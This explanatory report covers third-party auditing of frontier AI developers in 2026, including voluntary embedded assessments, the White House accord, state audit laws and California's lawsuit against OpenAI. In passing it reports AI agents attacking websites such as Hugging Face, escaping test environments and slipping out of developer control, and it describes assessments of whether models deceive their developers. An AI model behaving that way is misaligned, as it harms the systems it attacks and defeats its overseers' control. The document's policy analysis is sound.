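# Third-party audits of frontier AI developers without a central inspectorate

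## What an AI audit checks and who can require one

In a third-party audit of an AI developer, an organisation independent of the company uses non-public information to check the company's claims, systems and practices against a stated standard. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, namely OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others. Laws usually define them by the computing power they use in training and by their revenue or spending. The large ones publish a safety framework, a document that describes how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks. To check whether staff follow the framework, an outsider needs access to the company's internal test results, decision records and daily practices.

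Demands for such access grew sharply in 2026. AI agents (models that carry out chains of actions on their own) attacked business and government websites while their developers were testing their hacking ability, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, did the most to alert the public, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, though state legislators had already begun work on audits. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* presents his plan alongside the doubts of working auditors. California enacted two laws on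 auditors the same month, and nearly 30 countries backed a joint statement supporting independent evaluations. Six technology companies then signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and in December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### Audits, evaluations, certificates and inspections

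People who write about these plans use "evaluator" and "auditor" almost interchangeably. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" to cover assessing, evaluating, auditing and verifying. That is convenient for a survey of proposals, but a legislator who asks for an audit could get a set of test scores, which is not the same thing.

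*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the terms more exactly. Verification is confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's report of the computing power used for a training run. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that operates it. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that its information is accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. In a frontier AI audit, the auditor verifies the developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information for both.

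By that definition, very little of the work outsiders had done by the end of 2025 was an audit. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and those with more worked under confidential contracts. METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report. Brundage and colleagues single out that review as one of the first to reach the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how far a reader can rely on an audit's conclusions. Several of the paper's authors work at METR and at other organisations that might do more of this work if audits spread, which is a reason to treat their recommendations, more than their definitions, with some care.

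A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as whether it can write code that exploits a software flaw. Auditors often run such tests, but a score alone does not show whether the company acted as it said it would. A model may do well or badly on a hacking test whether or not the company follows its framework.

A certificate is a status that a product or company either has or lacks, and it usually brings some advantage. The safety mark of Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, appears on about 22 billion products a year. In 2025 a non-profit called Fathom promoted a certification scheme for AI through a California bill, SB 813. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), third-party panels would have tested models and applications, and companies that volunteered would have received a form of legal protection. An audit can lead to a certificate, but it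 can also end in a report full of reservations that gives the company no such advantage.

In a government inspection, a public body sends its own staff under its own legal powers, whereas a private auditor has whatever access a contract or statute provides. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. These were government evaluations done in collaboration with the companies, and neither institute was acting as an inspector who could insist on entry.

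### What auditors can examine

An auditor can begin by assessing whether the company's safety framework is strict enough. Brundage and colleagues insist on this step because a company that promises only to think about safety will pass any check of whether it keeps its promises. The auditor then checks compliance by reading release checklists, escalation logs and approval records, and by interviewing staff, since a written policy is poor evidence of what people do under a deadline.

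The most familiar kind of audit examines a model before release. The auditor needs versions that customers will never see, especially one with its safeguards switched off, which helps show the worst that could happen if the safeguards failed.

Harm can also begin with systems that have no outside customers. Developers use their own models inside the company (internal deployment), sometimes with wider permissions than the public product has. An auditor who examines only the flagship product can reach a correct and favourable conclusion about it but miss a riskier system used internally. Similarly, someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, can run it without any of the company's safeguards, however well the company protects its public service. Thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies, according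 to Brundage and colleagues.

A deployed system is the hardest of these objects to assess because the company can change its behaviour without changing the model, by altering the standing instructions, the filters or the tools the model can use. A finding that was accurate in March may therefore no longer describe the product in June.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should assess the company as a whole. Looking only at a part can lead to what they call an abstraction error, in which the auditor is right about that part but wrong about the whole. They propose that a lead auditor study the models and systems, the computing hardware and the company's governance together. This is much more than existing assessors do, and more than most companies have so far allowed.

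The kinds of harm an audit covers also depend on the rules it is conducted under. In Brundage and colleagues' comparison, California's frontier law (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act fully include information security, partly include misuse and unintended model behaviour, and leave out harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI fully includes the first three categories and partly includes the last. The same auditor with the same access could therefore have to report on more kinds of harm in the EU than in California. The Center for Democracy and Technology also worries that the industry's own proposals, most of which concern catastrophic risk, may leave out harms to civil rights.

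### One audit from start to finish

Larkfield, an invented developer, is about to release a model. The steps in this example follow the process that Brundage and colleagues propose. In its safety framework, Larkfield promises not to release a model that can give expert help with cyberattacks until outside testers have tried and failed to break the model's safeguards. It also promises to monitor every AI agent with access to the company's own code.

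Larkfield and an auditor first agree that the audit will cover both promises, as they apply to this model and to internal agents over the past six months. The audit will exclude biological and chemical risks, and the auditor must record that exclusion and the reason for it. The auditor then gets access to several versions of the model, including one without safeguards, in a secure computing environment that prevents Larkfield from watching the tests and the auditor from taking the model. Larkfield also hands over its release checklist and decision log, and lets the auditor interview staff from its safety, security and product teams.

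The auditor repeats a sample of Larkfield's own tests and obtains similar results. It confirms that the tested model is the one customers will get. It also tries to break the safeguards with methods it chose itself, and compares the dates in the decision log with what the staff remember.

The findings are mixed. The safeguards held, but a manager approved the release four days before the outside testers delivered their results. The company also broke its promise about monitoring. A coding agent worked inside the company for seven weeks with no one watching it, because the team that built it had not thought of it as a deployment.

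Larkfield now sees a draft and may correct factual errors. It corrects the length of the agent's run to five weeks. It also objects to the finding about the early approval, which it says was a formality. The auditor keeps the finding and records the objection next to it. In the final report, the auditor sets out the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and recommendations. The board and senior executives receive the full report, and in some regimes a regulator does too. The public gets a summary, with the auditor's statement that it is fair.

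In the last step, correction, Larkfield turns on the monitoring and the auditor checks that it works. Companies can often make such repairs before publication, which is good for safety, but the public may then read about a company with fewer problems than it had when the audit began.

Nothing in this story required Larkfield to do any of it. The company could have declined the audit, looked for a more lenient auditor, or read the report and left the agent unmonitored. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes Bogen, founder of the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

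### Four tasks and five ways to assign them

Lawmakers who want to require audits of a company like Larkfield have to decide who sets the standard, who approves auditors, who does the audit and who imposes sanctions.

The standard is the least developed part. Krywko found in September 2026 that no one had yet settled what a rigorous AI audit involves. The main general reference in the United States is a voluntary risk management framework from 2023 by the standards agency NIST. Under SB 53, California trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives public bodies the power to verify their claims (Ziosi 2026, *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer). This keeps the rules flexible while the technology changes, but an auditor working from such a law would hold a company largely to rules it wrote itself.

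Auditors also need a standard for their own conduct. SB 813 became law in 2026 in a different form from the previous year's certification scheme. Under the law, a state agency will convene working groups to write standards and procedures for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or recognises to assess AI developers.

An auditor may need only to be listed in a register to be approved. California's AB 1405 creates such a register and forbids anyone not on it to offer or conduct an AI audit. Accreditation goes further, because an authority formally confirms that the auditing body is competent and impartial. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" that could inspect AI auditors' work and revoke their credentials, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Specialist non-profits, accounting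 or law firms, security testers or a public agency could conduct the audits.

A developer may face a penalty or lose the right to sell, and an auditor who approves a false claim may lose its licence. Under a federal draft analysed in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the US attorney general, and in some circumstances state attorneys general, could sue developers for civil penalties. By contrast, signatories to the White House accord accepted no penalties, supervising agency or government certification, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*.

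A legislature can require an audit, a government can make one a condition of its purchases, and an insurer can make one a condition of cover. Brundage and colleagues favour the purchasing route, especially for health and defence, but concede that some developers sell nothing to governments and that a few hardly seek outside customers at all. If developers cannot give up a jurisdiction's market, that jurisdiction has a stronger option in a market-access condition, which bars anyone from selling the product there without the audit.

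A central inspectorate is one public body that has the power and staff to inspect every covered developer itself and that combines most of the four tasks. A body that only licenses auditors does not qualify. The table summarizes the five main views.

| View | Sets the standard | Approves auditors | Does the audit | Imposes sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary assessors | Developers, alone or together | No one; each developer chooses | Outside organisation under contract | No public authority; boards, customers and insurers may react |
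| Duties enforced by attorneys general | Legislature, often by reference to the developer's own framework | No separate body; the statute sets conditions | Outside organisation that the developer hires | Attorneys general, through the courts |
| Licensed private verifiers | Public agency with expert advice | Licensing agency | Licensed IVO | Licensing agency against verifiers; regulator or court against developers |
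| Regional market rules | Regional legislators and standards bodies | National authorities, which may recognise foreign auditors | Approved private body, at home or abroad | Market authorities, through fines, recalls or exclusion |
| Public inspectorate | Inspectorate, within its statute | No one, unless it uses contractors | Its own inspectors | Inspectorate, subject to the courts |

The regional row follows European product law. Manufacturers may declare that their own products comply, but for high-risk products an accredited private assessor, called a "notified body", must review the design and run tests. Public authorities later make spot checks. Mutual recognition, in which one jurisdiction accepts audits done under another's rules, would extend such a system across borders.

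In four of the five rows, a private organisation does the audit, so supporters of those four views disagree mainly about who vouches for the auditor and who acts on its findings. Existing laws do not fit neatly into single rows. California now regulates who may call themselves an AI auditor but does not yet require frontier developers to hire one, while Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Several bills in Congress, including the FRONTIER Act, would introduce outside checks nationwide. None had become law by November 2026, according to *United States*, Tam's overview of the new rules for developers and their business partners.

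## Outside assessors chosen by the developers

Even without a law requiring audits, a developer can choose an outside assessor and agree by contract on what the assessor will examine, see and publish. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, leaves the timing and depth of this work to the company, which may bring in assessors when it expects the most useful results. Some assessors check whether the company's own tests support its conclusions, while others test the model with their own methods.

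Few people who promote such agreements think they make laws unnecessary. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, which would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators, as Rubio-Licht reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026). People disagree mostly about how much agreements can achieve before there is a law, and whether they make a good law more likely.

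### The case for agreements

The most obvious advantage is speed. "Passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly," Amodei wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, and he wants companies to set standards together in the meantime. The dates support him. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, and one group of assessors planned to start work in OpenAI's offices about twelve weeks later. Illinois's governor signed an audit law, SB 315, in July 2026, but MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue need not commission audits under it until January 2028. This comparison somewhat overstates the agreements' advantage, since OpenAI's assessors have a narrower job than a compliance auditor.

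Supporters also expect invited assessors to see more. A company under a legal duty has reasons to hand over the minimum and leave the rest to its lawyers, whereas a company that wants the assessor's help may explain how its systems work. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one such case. Under a voluntary agreement, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its user, and so learned how the system was built. Its testers later found two new security flaws. They first thought OpenAI's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker, but further analysis showed they were wrong.

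That is good evidence for agreements about security testing, where the company and the tester want the same thing, but weaker evidence for audits of conduct. OpenAI had good reason to want to learn about a flaw in its product. A company may be less eager to help an outsider discover that a manager approved a release before the test results arrived, as happened at the fictional developer Larkfield.

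Expertise is scarce too. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. If a law required every developer to hire an auditor by the same date, the few people able to do such work would have even less time for each audit. With agreements, a developer can direct them to the riskiest question, but it also decides which question that is. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has suggested using the companies' own experts by having rivals, some of them Chinese, test each other's models before release.

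The last argument for private agreements is that they spare companies from conflicting state rules. California, New York and Illinois have each passed their own frontier law, while a company and its assessor can agree on a single scope for a model sold everywhere. But private agreements do not override state law. OpenAI will have to meet the Illinois duty in 2028 whatever it has arranged with its assessors, so agreements can prevent conflicting rules only if legislatures do not write them.

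### The pledges of September 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) proposes that each frontier company give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend. To assess alignment, it would examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei committed Anthropic to providing this access without waiting for competitors, and called on governments to require the same of them.

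He explained candidly that although Anthropic's published reports on its models already run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes this sentence to support its own argument that a long report is not necessarily complete. An evaluator who sits among the staff can find things that the company would not have thought, or wished, to report.

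Amodei cites banking as a precedent for embedding evaluators in AI companies, because supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Those supervisors come from a regulator and the bank cannot remove them, whereas an embedded evaluator stays only as long as the AI company keeps its promise to host one.

Altman replied the same day that evaluators with employee-like access were "a great idea, and we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. He promised details soon. Ten days later OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). In October METR defined "employee-like" more exactly, proposing that evaluators of unreleased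 models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including the training code and the company's simulation tools.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September President Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page document headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the executives: Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Amodei for Anthropic and Musk for xAI.

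The accord has four layers. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to keep them from hacking other systems. A team inside the company makes sure these controls work, and an outside assessor also evaluates them. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

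The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes wording under which "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The company decides what is intended, so an auditor could truthfully approve weak controls that work as designed. Because of this problem, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to begin with the strictness of a company's framework. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and none of the four layers provides for publishing them.

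Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) calls it voluntary and notes that Trump described the approach as "self-policing". The signatories did agree that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may conduct the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. A developer could even hire the firm that had helped design its controls. Desai would like minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, independent reviews of assessors' work and, where appropriate, accreditation.

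Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from stricter entry rules. Her description of the gap still holds up. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also notes that the document names no common auditor or single testing method, and leaves the companies to work out standards at regular meetings. Her commercial interest matters more to the remedy, because accreditation would favour established assurance firms over small research groups such as METR, which may know far more about how models misbehave. Desai partly concedes this, saying that technical evaluators understand models, assurance professionals understand internal controls and evidence, and neither background qualifies someone to assess everything.

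### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI announced its first agreements with outside assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The same week, California sued the company over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control in some 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. It said assessors would receive, depending on the task, some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models from different stages of training.

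Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has the most elaborate assignment. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The claims are that training did not reward models for working against their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that a model's reasoning would reveal it. For the first stage, Apollo gets access to selected released and unreleased models, training data, records of OpenAI's interventions in training, behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged, and researchers who can explain this material.

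METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards for success. It can sample versions of the model from that run, transcripts of the model's attempts at tasks and the monitoring records. METR sets its own priorities within those limits. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. The two have provisionally agreed on a further assessment, covering OpenAI's monitoring systems, but have not agreed on its scope.

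Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour in its models. Its staff planned to start six weeks of on-site work in early December, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has kept for internal use. They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and OpenAI's written arguments that its models are safe.

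Goodfire develops methods for interpreting the computations inside a model. Its researchers will watch training runs, help correct unwanted behaviour, and report their findings mainly to OpenAI's researchers. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work. It is closer to consulting than to an audit as Brundage and colleagues use the term, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

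Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce has editorial control over its report, though OpenAI may request redactions. Transluce is not allowed to publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the board may learn of problems with those models that the public does not.

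Access to employees drew the sharpest criticism. OpenAI approves in advance whom Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who knew about something like Larkfield's unmonitored agent but was not on the approved list could not discuss it with Apollo without OpenAI's involvement. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to meet other employees, that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

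These terms fall short of the September pledge, and Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Amodei's evaluators were also to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, and Altman promised the same, but thezvi observes that none of the four assignments covers this. All four concern models, training or tests. They could establish a good deal about whether OpenAI's models behave dangerously, but the public would still have to rely on the company's own account of its conduct.

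### What holds a voluntary promise in place

Reputation has been the main pressure on developers so far. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which publicly grades developers, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment partly because it works with a range of external testers. In November, critics took only days to compare Altman's words with the terms that Apollo and Transluce had published. A company that kept its terms secret would have been harder to catch. Reputation also influences only companies that care about a bad grade. xAI fell from fourth to seventh place in the index and received a failing grade.

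Customers can put more pressure on developers because they can take their money elsewhere. Desai thinks that executives who buy AI services need to know who assessed a product, which safeguards the assessor examined and what it left out. Otherwise they may mistake a narrow favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system. She cites a new service for AI agents that combines a standard audit of controls with quarterly technical tests. The service comes from the American accountants' institute and AIUC, a company that insures such agents. An insurer has a direct interest in honest results, since it pays if the assessor missed something. But a policy covers only insured losses, up to a limit, and the catastrophes that safety frameworks address could far exceed any limit an insurer would accept.

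Investors give developers reasons both to welcome outside assessment and to resist it. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public, and a serious safety failure could ruin an offering. But, as Prothom Alo notes, every new capability helps a company justify its next round of funding, and an assessor who delays a release also delays the revenue from it.

Selling shares also increases a developer's legal risk if it lies. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic has confidentially filed a draft of the registration document it needs for an offering. American investors can sue over materially false statements in the final version, and consumer protection law forbids companies to deceive their customers. These laws work best against false statements of fact. For example, a court could check a company's claim that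 an assessor had full access to its code. Altman's "we will do the same" is a promise without a deadline or a definition, and a plaintiff would have trouble proving that he never meant to keep it.

A company can make a promise harder to escape by giving it to someone who can enforce it. When OpenAI changed its corporate structure, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions in return for allowing the change, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). One requires the new corporation's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security. OpenAI made no comparable commitment to a public official when it pledged to embed evaluators.

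### Whether pilots lead to standards

The main objection to all these arrangements is that a developer can narrow or end them. OpenAI has already imposed some limits. It decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for further access, and it approves the staff Transluce sends. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, argues that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say over much of what the assessors investigate, or let it set different terms for each of them. Some of the differences in terms may reflect different tasks, but the final say is harder to defend. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed also considered the November terms a retreat from Altman's pledge. Ending an arrangement is even easier than narrowing it, because OpenAI can let a six-week or four-month pilot expire without breaking any agreement.

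Supporters reply, with some justification, that someone has to try embedded assessment before anyone can write sensible rules for it. In a pilot with Google DeepMind, AVERI, the auditing institute that Brundage leads, tested a model without showing Google the test prompts, which a developer could use to prepare the model for the test. MINT Research regards the pilot as one way to provide access once the law requires it, and legislators can now cite it if a company claims that secret tests are impractical. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published in May, gives the company's own advice on evaluations, which OpenAI says it hopes will inform new standards.

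A pilot can set a low standard as easily as a high one. If the first embedded assessors work without access to Slack and speak only to approved employees, the next developer can call those terms normal, and a legislature looking for established practice may copy them. As a precaution, Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, and it will record its working conditions under a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. This record would show lawmakers which kinds of access a company withholds when it is free to do so.

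Standards alone would not make a company act on what assessors find. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluation also needs a way to tell affected outsiders when checks fail and a duty to correct deficiencies. Neither the accord nor the November agreements require OpenAI to delay a release if an assessor objects. OpenAI and Transluce intend to conduct a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access and information on how test results affect release decisions. They have not settled the details, and OpenAI can still decline.

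## Audit duties enforced by attorneys general

A legislature can make audits compulsory without creating an inspectorate. It can require developers to hire auditors and rely on the state's attorney general, who already enforces consumer protection law, to sue those that do not comply. Illinois became the first state to do this for frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. California and New York law then had no similar audit duty, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The bill had passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

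### What Illinois requires

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The audit duty covers only a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A developer below that threshold owes no audit, however capable its model is.

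Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency from 1 January 2027, and pay fees that cover the cost of administering the act. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as large if that is later, a company must also hire an auditor every year. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports could appear well after January 2028.

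The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the act, which contains most of the developer's duties. The developer must publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of models it uses internally. Section 10 also requires the developer to publish a report with each new model and regularly send the agency summaries of risks from internal use, and it forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection come under other sections, so the auditor does not have to check them.

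Illinois does not license auditors. An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. The second requirement is hard to apply while, as Krywko found, no one has settled what a rigorous AI audit involves. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the results. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and decides whether to rehire it the next year.

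The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. It may require the auditor to read them on site, and may restrict copying and note-taking. The act does not mention access to the models themselves. An auditor who wanted to test a version of a model without safeguards would have to argue that this access was reasonably necessary for the audit.

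In the report, the auditor states whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommends improvements. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. The report must include the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs it. At the fictional developer Larkfield, the report would have to include the five weeks when the coding agent ran without monitoring, if the auditor judged that lapse material.

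Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. It may remove trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removes. It must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterwards. The attorney general may request access, but the act again provides for a redacted version. A developer under suspicion therefore chooses what to redact before the attorney general sees the report, and the attorney general would probably need a subpoena or court order to see the rest.

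Only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Private citizens have no right to sue under the act. The penalties apply to a developer that fails to get the audit, misleads the public about its risk management or breaks its own framework. Receiving an unfavourable audit report is not a violation, but the report may describe a violation.

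The Illinois General Assembly also prepared for federal rules. The state's emergency management agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for audits and incident reporting are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer may then choose to follow the federal standard instead, but it violates the Illinois act if it fails to meet that standard. Illinois could therefore enforce even nonbinding federal guidance against a developer that had chosen to follow it.

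### What the audit leaves untested

Like California's SB 53, the Illinois act leaves developers to write most of the rules that an auditor would hold them to. Section 10 lists the subjects a framework must address but sets no minimum level of safety for any of them. For instance, a developer must describe the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous, but it may choose those thresholds itself.

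If Larkfield drops its promise to monitor internal agents, it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days, which may embarrass it. But the next auditor can then no longer report an unmonitored agent as a breach. The penalties also give companies a reason to write vague commitments, because they can be fined for breaking precise ones. Illinois does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is strict enough or to test a model, so an auditor could confirm that Larkfield ran every test it had promised without considering whether the tests were any good.

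The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the audit further, because it covers only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, through weapons, autonomous crime or a model's escape from control. The threshold for reporting an actual incident is also high, so a developer could lose control of its agents many times without having to tell Illinois. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would qualify only if it caused injury, death or harm on that scale, or if a model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

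### New York's bills on verifiers

New York State Senate bill S10373 (2026) would add a yearly check by a verifier to the RAISE Act. The verifier would use the developer's own framework as the standard but would have to point out where it is too unclear to assess properly, which would make vague promises less attractive. The verifier would also check whether the developer's redactions were lawful and whether its statements to the public and to officials contradicted the findings.

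New York's attorney general could inspect the unredacted report on request, a stronger power than in Illinois. The verifier, rather than the developer, would publish the summary. Until 2029 a developer could choose any verifier it had no financial ties to. After that it could hire only a verifier accredited by the state office that administers the RAISE Act, which would bring New York closer to the licensing approach of California's SB 813. The office could also bar a verifier's employees from working for a frontier developer for a time after they leave the verifier. The maximum penalties would be the same as in Illinois.

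Senator Gounardes introduced S10373 on 15 May 2026, and it went to the Committee on Internet and Technology. The Assembly has its own bill on verifiers, A11636. Neither had become law by July, when Latham & Watkins compared the states' rules.

### Why a single state might be enough

Illinois's audit duty extends to companies without offices in the state. The disclosure rule applies to any large developer that develops, deploys or operates a frontier model even partly in Illinois. A company in San Francisco could avoid the duty only by giving up its Illinois customers, which would cost far more than an audit. Developers normally train and test a model once for the whole country, so changes made to satisfy an Illinois auditor would also protect people elsewhere.

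As the act stands, this power over the market is limited. A developer without a current disclosure statement may not operate in Illinois, but the penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. The right to sell does not depend on the audit, so a company that skipped it could pay the fine and keep selling.

Supporters can also point to the similarity of the state laws. Illinois closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer could write one framework for all three states, and an auditor who had checked it for Illinois would have done most of the work S10373 would require. But although Illinois has a procedure for accepting federal standards, it has none for accepting another state's audit, so the auditor would have to plan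 the work to satisfy each state separately.

The political argument for this approach is that Congress has not acted. At the signing, Pritzker said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling, the Daily Herald reported. Attorneys general already exist, and they can share the work. A coalition of them was investigating OpenAI in June 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026). After the Hugging Face attack, Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a group that demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

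### California's suit against OpenAI

California does not require audits of frontier developers, so its lawsuit against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 shows what an attorney general can do with older laws. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). He sued even though AI investment had helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus, as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports.

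The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models during training and experiments while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. In the weeks before the attack, the company allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment. By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

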